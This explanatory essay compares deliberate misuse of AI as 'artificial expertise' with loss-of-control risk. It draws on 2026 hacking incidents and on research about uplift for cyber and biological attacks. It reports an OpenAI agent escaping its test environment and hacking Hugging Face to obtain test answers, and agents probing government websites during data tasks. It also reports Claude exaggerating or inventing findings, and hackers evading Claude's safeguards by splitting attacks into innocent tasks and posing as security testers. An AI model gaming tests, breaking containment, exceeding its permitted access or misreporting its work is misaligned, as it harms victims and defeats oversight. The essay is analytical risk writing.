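# Misuse of AI as "Artificial Expertise", Compared with Loss-of-Control Risk

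## What are misuse, "artificial expertise" and loss of control?

Misuse and loss of control are two ways artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to pursue their own harmful goal. In loss of control, AI systems act outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily stop or reverse. Many people worry about both but disagree about which danger is nearer or larger, and so about which precautions should come first.

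Two episodes that became public in mid-2026 show the difference. In June, *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reported that an amateur had broken into companies with the help of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. The agents came from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude. A month later, an agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, without being told to. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit known software flaws. The agent got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the hidden answers to the test.

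These cases differ in who supplied the harmful goal. The amateur wanted to get into those companies, whereas OpenAI wanted a test score, and no person chose the break-in at Hugging Face as a way to get it.

The Hugging Face case is slightly less clear, because the agent was being tested on hacking and OpenAI had loosened the protections that normally block dangerous hacks. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair description of the behaviour, since hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Woodward seems right that the agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, though Hobbhahn also seems right that it used unacceptable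 means.

A clearer example surfaced in September. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) combines reporting by The New York Times with findings by Transluce, a research lab that works on AI oversight. In May and June, OpenAI agents were given mundane data-collection tasks, and nobody asked them to hack anything. When they struggled to get the data from websites, they turned to hacking techniques. They probed an Australian government public health site, the University of New Mexico's digital library and a site called Data USA. Transluce counted few probes and found no evidence that any had worked. *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports a more serious account from Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who announced that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to the country's healthcare systems.

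### Misalignment, and where loss of control belongs

The agents that probed those websites were at least slightly misaligned. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. It can be harmless. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2021) describes a programmer who wanted a robot vacuum to stop bumping into furniture and trained an AI by rewarding it for not hitting the bumper sensors. The AI learned to drive the vacuum backwards, because there were no sensors on the back.

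Loss of control in the full sense means that the people responsible cannot readily stop a system or undo what it has done. A vacuum cleaner does not meet this definition, because anyone can switch it off. The Hugging Face breach was much more serious, and Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker that the test appeared to be neither well sealed off nor well monitored. The damage Hugging Face disclosed consisted of several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. This was a failure of containment, but Stokel-Walker does not report any difficulty in stopping the system or reversing its actions.

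The standard reference for classifying these risks is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions include reliability problems and loss of control. Systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, which can arise even when nobody misuses AI and no system malfunctions.

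The placement makes sense if "malfunction" means any behaviour the makers did not intend, but less sense if it suggests a breakdown. The agent in the Hugging Face case combined several vulnerabilities and kept working through thousands of actions, much as a capable human intruder would.

### "Artificial expertise"

In the context of misuse, "artificial expertise" means specialist knowledge or skilled work that AI gives a wrongdoer, who would otherwise have to learn the skill or hire someone who has it. *The Threat Does Not Need to Be Superintelligent* (Lingenfelter, 2026) describes the roles this way: "A bad actor supplies the purpose. The model supplies leverage." The leverage can be advice, as when a chatbot explains how a piece of malicious code works, or labour, as when an agent writes the code and runs it.

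Artificial expertise can be cheap. *Malla* (2024), a study of underground services that run on large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), found malicious code offered at $5 to $199, compared with $399 from traditional malware vendors. Those are early prices for early models, and they don't show whether the cheaper code worked as well. Cheap expertise might matter a great deal because so many people have a motive to do harm, but that is a separate argument.

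The phrase "artificial expertise" has no traceable author. It does not appear in *Near-Term Risks of an Obedient Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the discussion forum The Motte where one might expect to find it. The post treats AI as a "force multiplier" for bad people in hacking, misinformation and scams, and its writer credits the basic idea to Schneier. The phrase is therefore best taken as a handy label, not an established term.

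The post also criticizes the usual answer to AI risk, making AI obey human commands, because "given how awful humans can be", this only replaces one problem with another. An agent that does exactly what its user intends is perfectly aligned with that user, even if the user is a thief who wants help stealing. The post predicts that hacking will be a contest between governments and large corporations, with criminal groups unlikely to get both the best AI and the resources to run it. An amateur with 14 victims is only one case, but it is evidence against that forecast.

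The expertise a person gains from AI is measured by uplift, which is how much more they achieve with AI than with the best tools available without it. If a model gives a would-be poisoner a correct answer that could also be found in a library book, the uplift is roughly nil, even if the transcript looks alarming.

Developers try to prevent or detect harmful use through safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, and banning accounts. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted on this finding although it did not prove that the models would give such help.

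Monitoring and bans work only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them on their own machines, so the developer cannot monitor how people use it or take it back.

### Where the idea came from

Concern that AI could help criminals predates ChatGPT. In February 2017, experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met at a workshop at the University of Oxford. A year later, 26 authors published the results in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). They expected AI to lower the cost of attacks that had so far required human labour, intelligence and expertise, so that more people could carry out a given kind of attack, at a faster rate and against more targets.

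Brundage and colleagues gave spear phishing as one example, where the attacker writes a deceptive message to suit a particular victim. A tailored message is more likely to work than a mass mailing, but it takes more effort, so attackers have had to choose between reaching many people and tailoring each message. Automation reduces that effort, so attackers can send tailored messages to more people. Brundage and colleagues also expected some attacks that people could hardly manage without AI, such as steering a swarm of thousands of tiny drones.

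They described AI safety research as dealing with unintended harm, and they wanted to study practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". They explicitly set aside dangers that arise among people who mean no harm, such as companies cutting corners on safety as they race each other, though they called these dangers real and urgent. The misuse and loss-of-control accounts therefore differ partly because researchers divided up the work, which need not mean that they disagree about the facts.

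Schneier's 2021 essay describes both concerns. Someone might feed an AI the world's tax codes and tell it to find profitable loopholes, or an AI might exploit a loophole inadvertently while pursuing another goal. Both scenarios require only programs that optimise for a target and lack the context that people take for granted, not evil machines or superintelligence.

Schneier considered the inadvertent kind more dangerous, "because we might never know it happened". His example is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. The company hid this for more than ten years, but its engineers knew about it. An AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might find the same trick without any human knowing.

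By 2026 Schneier thought that what had been mostly science fiction five years earlier was starting to happen. *AI doesn't have to go rogue to break the world* (2026), adapted from his talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, keeps the distinction and the ranking. It also compares King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for but had wished for the wrong thing, with the golem of Prague, a clay figure given the sensible task of guarding the ghetto but no limits on how to do it. The agents that went looking for public statistics and ended up probing a government website resemble the golem.

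It is harder to say whether the ranking is right. The ranking depends on how easily a harm escapes notice, not on how bad the harm is. The incidents of 2026 give it some support. People did find out about them, but Albanese complained that OpenAI took three months to alert Australia.

### Kinds of evidence about misuse

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sets out three stages for assessing how far the evidence for a malicious use of AI has moved from forecast to proof. For an AI system X and a malicious use Y, the stages are Plausibility (whether X can do Y at all), Performance (how well X does Y) and Observed use (whether people use X for Y in practice).

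Plausibility, in their sense, has to be tested, and a persuasive argument is not enough. Thinking up the possible harms is an earlier step, which they call risk identification, and most of what Brundage and colleagues did in 2018 belongs there. Plausibility is usually tested by red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to get the system to do the harmful thing, or something close to it, even once. Showing that a system can devise new harmless chemicals can be enough at this stage, because such a system might plausibly devise harmful ones.

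A great advantage of plausibility testing is that developers can do it before they release a model. Its weakness is that negative results are hard to interpret. Goldstein and Sastry mention a finding that a model did better when the request began with "Take a deep breath". If such a small change can matter, a failed attempt may show only that the testers missed the right wording or didn't give the model the right tools. Their partial remedy is a safety margin, which lets testers count Y as plausible if the system comes close enough that later improvements could enable it to do Y.

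At the Performance stage, researchers ask whether a wrongdoer would bother to use AI. They consider its quality, reliability and cost, and whether it improves on other methods, including a human working without AI. This stage covers uplift and many capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, usually with no human wrongdoer involved. A high score suggests that a model could help a wrongdoer, but the test doesn't show whether that person might misunderstand the answer or get stuck at a step it didn't cover. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a test may also miss a dangerous ability.

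Evidence of Observed use comes from companies' monitoring of their own customers, from journalists and other investigators, and from incident databases. Examples include Kashif's report of the 14 companies and the underground services in *Malla*. Researchers can learn what actual wrongdoers choose to do only from this kind of evidence. But wrongdoers hide, and Goldstein and Sastry warn that selection effects may make the recorded cases atypical. A careless offender is easier to find than a careful one, and a person who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no trace in any developer's logs.

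## Why would cheap expertise make wrongdoers more dangerous?

The argument depends on a distinction Schneier drew in July 2026 in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*. Skill is roughly what people know how to do themselves, and ability is what they can get done. For most of history the two were effectively the same. Computers separated them, because a program lets people use the skill of whoever wrote it.

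Schneier's example is hacking. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The claim was partly bravado, but their abilities depended on their own knowledge of computers. "Script kiddies", as other hackers mockingly called them, knew very little and ran tools that other people had written. As those tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier made a similar point earlier in *Strong Cryptography Can't Protect a Weak System*, where he wrote that an exotic attack is difficult only for the first person who uses it, because everyone else can reuse the script.

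AI widens the gap further. Someone running an old attack script was stuck if it failed, but an AI agent can try something else. Schneier thinks most current AI systems can carry out cyberattacks with minimal prompting, although skilled users get better results from all of them.

Any doctor could explain how to poison someone untraceably, and any bridge engineer could explain where to put the explosives, yet murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. Schneier attributes this to the long process of learning these skills, which he says also instils a moral code. One reader, commenting under the essay, suggested that training also filters people out, because teachers tend to fail students they consider dangerous and people with poor impulse control rarely last through a decade of study. Someone who gets the ability from an AI receives no such moral education and isn't screened in this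 way.

Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, applied similar reasoning to mass killing in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). A person who could release a plague today is probably a molecular biologist with a PhD, a stable personality and a promising career to lose. Such people very rarely want to kill strangers. Amodei fears that AI will give the skills of a PhD virologist to the "disturbed loner" who does want to.

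Amodei credits Bill Joy, who was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, with the starting point of this argument. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to make mass destruction possible with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. He also wrote of the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years: "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist." Most of the argument is already in Joy's essay, but Amodei adds that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, and that AI could break the correlation.

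Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some people want to do serious harm but lack the skill.
2. Their lack of skill is a large part of what stops them.
3. AI can supply the missing skill cheaply.
4. Defenders don't gain enough from AI to cancel this out.

If these claims are all true, cheap expertise leads to more harm. The claims about skill fit hacking better than biological weapons, but the claim about defenders fits biological weapons better.

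### Do people with the motive lack the skill?

An obvious objection is that many terrorists are well educated. The social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world for *Why are there so many engineers among Islamic radicals* (2009). Their book *Engineers of Jihad* reports that engineers are strongly over-represented among the graduates in violent Islamist groups, both in Muslim countries and in the West.

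Schneier could still be right that terrorist engineers are rare, since even a surprising number of engineers among terrorists would be a tiny fraction of all engineers. But the finding fits poorly with his explanation, because if engineering courses instilled a restraining moral code, we would expect few engineers among violent graduates.

Amodei replies that this is a selection effect. If a successful attack takes a lot of ability, the people who succeed will be very able, even if most able people have no interest in attacking anyone. This seems right about successful attackers, but it doesn't explain the engineers very well. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Engineers of Jihad* (2009), a summary of a talk by Hertog, the cause may be a way of thinking rather than recruitment for technical skills. Gambetta and Hertog also found almost no engineers among violent left-wing extremists,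 who presumably needed bomb-makers just as much.

However, Amodei's argument doesn't depend on a negative correlation between skill and motive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a population of a billion, one person in 100,000 wants to commit mass murder and one in 10,000 has the skill. If skill and motive are unrelated, 10,000 people have the motive and only one of them has the skill. If skilled people are ten times as likely as everyone else to have the motive, about ten people have both. In both cases nearly everyone with the motive lacks the skill, so giving everyone the skill would greatly increase the number of dangerous people.

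It is harder to tell whether wrongdoers would use this expertise, and Amodei says the best objection to his view is that they might not. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. It could also take months, and most disturbed loners may not have the patience. Amodei answers that motives change, that ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers put in time and effort, and that a rare motive "only has to materialize once". He still thinks an attack probably won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible.

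The answer is persuasive for a pandemic, where one attack could kill millions, but it is little help in estimating how soon such an attack might happen. Ordinary cybercrime doesn't raise the same question about motive, because it makes money.

### Is lack of skill what stops them?

Hacking is largely limited by a lack of expertise. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that the world has far more vulnerable companies than trained attackers. Trained attackers are scarce partly because software companies pay well for much the same skills. Many targets are easy. In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. An attacker needs a laptop but no controlled materials. Fear of arrest also limits the number of attackers, and easier access to expertise would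 not necessarily change that.

Weapons are different because making them takes materials and money as well as skill. Murphy and Stone note that making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory, and making a radiological one requires radioactive material. An AI can explain how to use the equipment, but the user may still be unable to afford it.

Materials are easier to obtain than one might hope, though. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. But turning a DNA sequence into a weapon takes many more steps. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, lists production, scale-up, stabilisation, testing and dissemination among them, each requiring different skills. Even the government-backed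 US and Soviet programmes had agents fail partway through. A contagious agent would be easier to disseminate because it spreads by itself, but someone would still have to make it.

An invented example shows how much the remaining barriers matter. Imagine an attack with three steps, where an unaided person has a 0.1 chance of completing the first step, 0.2 the second and 0.2 the third. The chance of completing all three is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004, so 0.4% of attempts succeed. Now suppose that AI raises the chance at the first step to 0.9 and does nothing for the others. The overall chance becomes 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036, or 3.6%. If 1,000 people each try once, the expected results are:

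| Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fail at step 1 | 900 | 100 |
| Fail at step 2 | 80 | 720 |
| Fail at step 3 | 16 | 144 |
| Succeed | 4 | 36 |

AI's help with the first step alone raises the number of successes ninefold, but 964 of the 1,000 people still fail, most of them at steps where AI didn't help. Even if its help with the first step were perfect, the success rate couldn't exceed 4% unless AI also helped with other steps.

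The danger therefore depends heavily on which steps AI makes easier. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes measuring how far AI lowers the cost of each stage of an attack, much as economists measure inflation. It identifies finding vulnerabilities, writing the code to exploit them and sophisticated social engineering (tricking people into giving access) as stages that have limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. Help with a stage that was already easy would change much less.

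### Can AI supply the missing skill?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the effect of assistance as a schematic formula:

effective capability = *f*(user's own capability, AI's capability, external access)

Here *f* is an unspecified function, and "external access" means the relevant outside resources that the user and the AI can reach together. The formula is uncalibrated and has no units, so it can't be used to make numerical predictions. It does capture how the same model may transform what one person can do and be nearly useless to another. It also allows for the possibility that AI makes someone worse at a task, for instance because they trust bad advice.

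The main reason to doubt that AI can do much for a novice is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at one institute designed it, and a factory at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, was supposed to produce it. The factory had detailed protocols and samples of the agent, but its staff couldn't make the weapon until some of the designers came to work alongside them. Even then, adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments. The whole effort took five years, and the weapon differed from the original.

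A beginner with a chatbot would seem to have little chance of succeeding where trained staff with samples and written instructions failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that beginners can't recognise the mistakes in an AI's advice. Even correct advice wouldn't give them laboratory skills, and some of the knowledge exists only in teams that have worked together.

Amodei replies that AI offers more than a set of instructions. He compares it to technical support, which helps a nontechnical person through a complicated problem by responding to what goes wrong. The process might last weeks or months. A static protocol can't respond this way, so the Soviet case may be weaker evidence about AI than it first appears.

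The Virology Capabilities Test, built by the nonprofit SecureBio, provides some evidence for this. It covers the troubleshooting part of tacit knowledge by describing or showing a virology experiment that has gone wrong and asking why. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told the 80,000 Hours podcast that experts who answered only questions in their own specialities scored 22%, teams of experts about 40%, and OpenAI's best model in early 2025 about 45%.

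This makes it hard to argue that AI can offer only textbook knowledge. But a model that scored 45% was still wrong more than half the time, and a novice would have struggled to tell which answers were wrong. Newer models are much stronger, so this weakness may not last. The test also leaves out physical handling, as Moulange acknowledges, and it can't show whether one person could replace a team.

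In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that tacit knowledge is an overrated barrier. They examine a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire difficult practical skills without joining an expert team. Its relevance to AI is less clear because he did it before modern chatbots existed. Making an explosive is also a different task from growing a virus. The conversations with the models are better evidence that written guidance is available, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that people can have accurate guidance and still fail.

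Moulange notes that earlier terrorist programmes made elementary mistakes, such as using the vaccine strain of a pathogen when they wanted the dangerous one, and he thinks an AI could help people avoid such errors. Amodei mentions that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola, even though Seiichi Endo, whom he mistakenly calls its leader, had trained in virology. Aum had some expertise but not enough, and it also lacked resources. Better advice might have solved part of that problem.

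Only experiments with real people can settle how large the effect on novices is. Amodei says Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas.

### More attackers, faster attackers and more targets

Most of the debate about biology concerns novices becoming capable. But AI can also make skilled attackers faster, and it can make attacks cheap enough to use on people who weren't worth targeting before. Brundage and colleagues expected all three effects. They also thought AI might make some people more willing to attack, so motives could change as abilities grow.

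AI agents can do routine work for skilled attackers, who have more ideas and potential victims than they have time for. These attackers don't need AI to teach them anything, so tacit knowledge is a much weaker objection here. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier's site, argues that AI can be useful to an attacker without being better than a human at the whole job, as long as it excels in speed, scale, scope or sophistication. The essay expects the most skilled hackers to keep an edge "for now".

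Cheaper expertise makes more targets worth attacking. Murphy and Stone explain that a profit-seeking criminal won't launch an attack that costs more than it is likely to bring in. As an invented example, suppose breaking into a small firm takes $5,000 of skilled labour and yields $2,000 on average. Such criminals leave the firm alone, so it seems safe even though its security is terrible. If AI cuts the cost to $500, attacking the same firm becomes profitable. Murphy and Stone think many companies have been relying on attacks being too expensive, perhaps without realising it.

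These effects multiply each other. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks the risk from a type of cyberattack into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does. In the three-step example, AI raised expected successes from 4 to 36. If it also let each of the 1,000 people make ten attempts instead of one, with the same chance of success each time, the expected number would be 360.

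Murray and colleagues also consider "target uplift", meaning that AI may let attackers go after larger, richer and better-defended victims. A criminal group might do this as well as attacking more small firms.

Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack and estimated that the AI of the time increased the risk in seven. No single factor explained the increase. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, which counts against the view that it mainly helps amateurs. But the estimates are unreliable, because human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, and the team used language models to simulate experts for the rest. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

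### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use AI too, and they need much the same knowledge as attackers. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix it. Schneier, who doubts that safeguards on AI models can last, puts his hopes in using AI for defence. One commenter under his essay reported that six months of running AI over a company's code had made it much harder to attack. Another pointed out that a defence that stops one script kiddie stops all of them, so more attackers needn't mean more break-ins. Such a defence works less well against AI agents that change their approach when the first one fails.

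Murphy and Stone draw on earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe on what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. At low levels of investment, extra effort tends to favour the attacker, who needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. At high levels it favours the defender, because an unchanging system has a finite number of flaws and a thorough enough search could find them all. Real systems keep changing, so defenders never quite complete that search.

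Large technology companies may be able to reach the level at which defence wins. Google has already used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and fixed it before release. But Murphy and Stone worry most about companies that run old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install fixes. AI can't help these companies if they don't use it, and they tend to spend more on security only after a successful attack. AI could therefore benefit defenders greatly overall and still leave many of them worse off.

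Biology looks less favourable for defenders. A contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop vaccines or treatments, and get them to huge numbers of people. Amodei hopes AI will speed this up, but he expects much of the damage would usually happen before a response was ready. This is part of why he worries more about biology than about hacking, even though he wrote in January 2026 that AI-led cyberattacks had already happened and that he knew of no biological attack that had used AI.

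## What do recorded hacking cases show?

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI-led cyberattacks had already happened, and his company had by then published a detailed example. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a "handful" of them.

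The hackers built their system around Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs. A person entered a target, and the system divided the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. It needed a human's approval before it exploited a weakness and before the final theft of data. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours on a break-in that took two to ten minutes of a person's time.

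Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. This estimate covers carrying out the attack, and presumably leaves out the work of building the system. The human share was small, but it included choosing the targets and deciding what to steal.

Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. The previous section's worry that novices can't recognise an AI's errors seems less serious in hacking than in biology, because even a novice can test a password by trying it.

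Anthropic warned that less experienced groups could now potentially mount attacks on this scale. That was a forecast. The group Anthropic had observed, GTG-1002, was capable, well funded and professionally organised, and it got a lot done with very little human labour.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an Anthropic study by Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), shows more about ordinary misuse than one dramatic case can. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations.

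Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used AI to develop malware. The accounts were only some of those that Anthropic banned, and Guru and colleagues picked them because Anthropic had enough detail to classify their techniques, so the figure doesn't measure the share of hackers who use AI to write malware or the share of malware that AI writes. The category also ranged from code for getting into other programs to scripts for managing accounts automatically, and someone who writes malware may never use it.

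Far fewer people used AI once they were inside a victim's network. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another. Those accounts had a higher average risk score, at 56.4 compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and adds points for the threat the person poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. A more traditional formula would multiply these factors, so a zero for any of them would make the total zero. Guru and colleagues chose to add them instead because they wanted to catch dangerous behaviour early. Someone who has built working malware can therefore score highly without any known victims. The score measures how concerned defenders should be, but it doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed.

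The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping people carry out more sophisticated attacks, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The score also includes the model's contribution, so the share could also have risen because the models improved while the attackers stayed much the same, which would still be bad news.

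They also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but a rising share of high scores among selected accounts can't show that there are more attackers.

The study has some bearing on whether AI helps novices. After removing technical skill from the score, Guru and colleagues found that more skilled users still tended to score higher on what remained, but the correlation was only 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second half of the year, more people with low or middling skill also used AI for live attacks, not just for preparation. These findings are hard to weigh because Anthropic had to judge people's skill partly from their activity on Claude, where good work might be Claude's own.

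### Spies, students and criminals

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The most extensive hacking case involves GTG-20006, a Russia-linked group that Anthropic connects to the espionage group Midnight Blizzard. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took email records from at least eight of them, along with the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

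GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, though people still chose each target. Its most interesting use of AI was keeping its malware hidden. Security companies normally slow hackers down by learning to recognise their malware, which forces the hackers to spend time writing a new version. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rewrite it until they didn't. Detecting malware could become much less useful to defenders if attackers can replace it with almost no effort.

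CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a second group, GTG-10007, as "an exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates". Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates, both studying computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. AI may have let them do work that usually takes years of experience, but they were not novices.

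GTG-10007 targeted about 50 organisations. It took student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and obtained citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Its AI agents also searched for unknown security flaws while their owners were away, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, used Claude in much the same way. One affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work.

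Anthropic adds that the people directing such attacks often may not have understood the networks they were in. This makes it harder to separate novices from experts, because an experienced thief can be a beginner with a particular company's software and get the missing knowledge from AI during the attack.

The case that best fits the fear that AI makes expertise easy to get is that of a lone French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons). In spring 2026 this person targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got into at least 14. Claude helped the hacktivist exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. The hacktivist also used tens of millions of rows of stolen data to build a search engine that let anyone look up people connected with a political movement by name.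 Anthropic presents this as AI turning a low-level hacktivist into a serious threat. It's unclear how much the person knew beforehand, but even a very good programmer would have struggled to do all this in a few months without help.

### JadePuffer and the attacks on Asian governments

In the summer of 2026, security companies began finding AI-run attacks themselves. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. Ransomware scrambles a victim's data so the attacker can demand payment to restore it. The agent got into one server, used it to reach a second, encrypted 1,342 configuration items there and deleted databases.

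Clark had good reasons to think a model was directing the attack. The attack code contained long explanations of its purpose, which people rarely write in code they will use once. When a login failed, the agent found the cause and fixed the problem in 31 seconds.

People did some of the work, so "start to finish" is an exaggeration. Clark himself told CyberScoop (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*) that a person set up the operation, provided its servers and chose the victim. The agent also logged in to the victim's database with an administrator's password that it hadn't found during the attack. Clark's team doesn't know where the password came from, but a person had probably obtained it earlier.

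The attack was incompetent as extortion. The agent never saved the encryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the data even by paying. The payment address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, but it is also an active wallet. Clark couldn't tell whether the attacker owned it or the model had made up the note from its training data. In Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), the security researcher Aaron Walton judged that the operator looked distinctly unskilled.

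This seems right, but it isn't very comforting. An unskilled extortionist with a capable agent can accidentally destroy the company data they are trying to hold for ransom, even though a skilled one would have a business reason to keep the decryption key. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports that JadePuffer later returned to the server it had first entered, with ransomware designed to destroy AI model files.

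The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* describes an attack from about the same time. It reports that the security firm Hunt.io found hundreds of the attackers' files on a server the attackers had left open to the public. They used Hermes, an open-source agent, and set it to run commands without asking for approval. Hermes explored the ministry's network, searched files and looked for ways to gain more access.

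The attackers had compromised several systems, but Hunt.io found no sign that they had taken data out. It doesn't know how they first got in. They were probably Chinese-speaking, and they had custom malware and scripts written for the ministry. AI can write custom scripts too, and leaving the server open was careless, so these tools don't necessarily mean that the attackers were experienced hackers.

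Attackers also used Hermes in Taiwan, alongside another open-source agent. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, that operation reached the national nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack in August 2026, so it is one of the few cases that don't rest entirely on a company's account. The Thai ministry has not publicly acknowledged the attack on it.

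### The Binance theft

The largest loss came from an attack in which AI's known role was small. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) summarises Binance's report. In June, an employee downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallets that hold its cryptocurrency.

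In September a second engineer interviewed for a job at a fake company, met its supposed chief executive on a video call and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' computers. Nine days later they started moving the money. Binance froze about $2.85 billion. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

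The table puts these cases side by side. The entries on AI's part are rough, because investigators measured different things.

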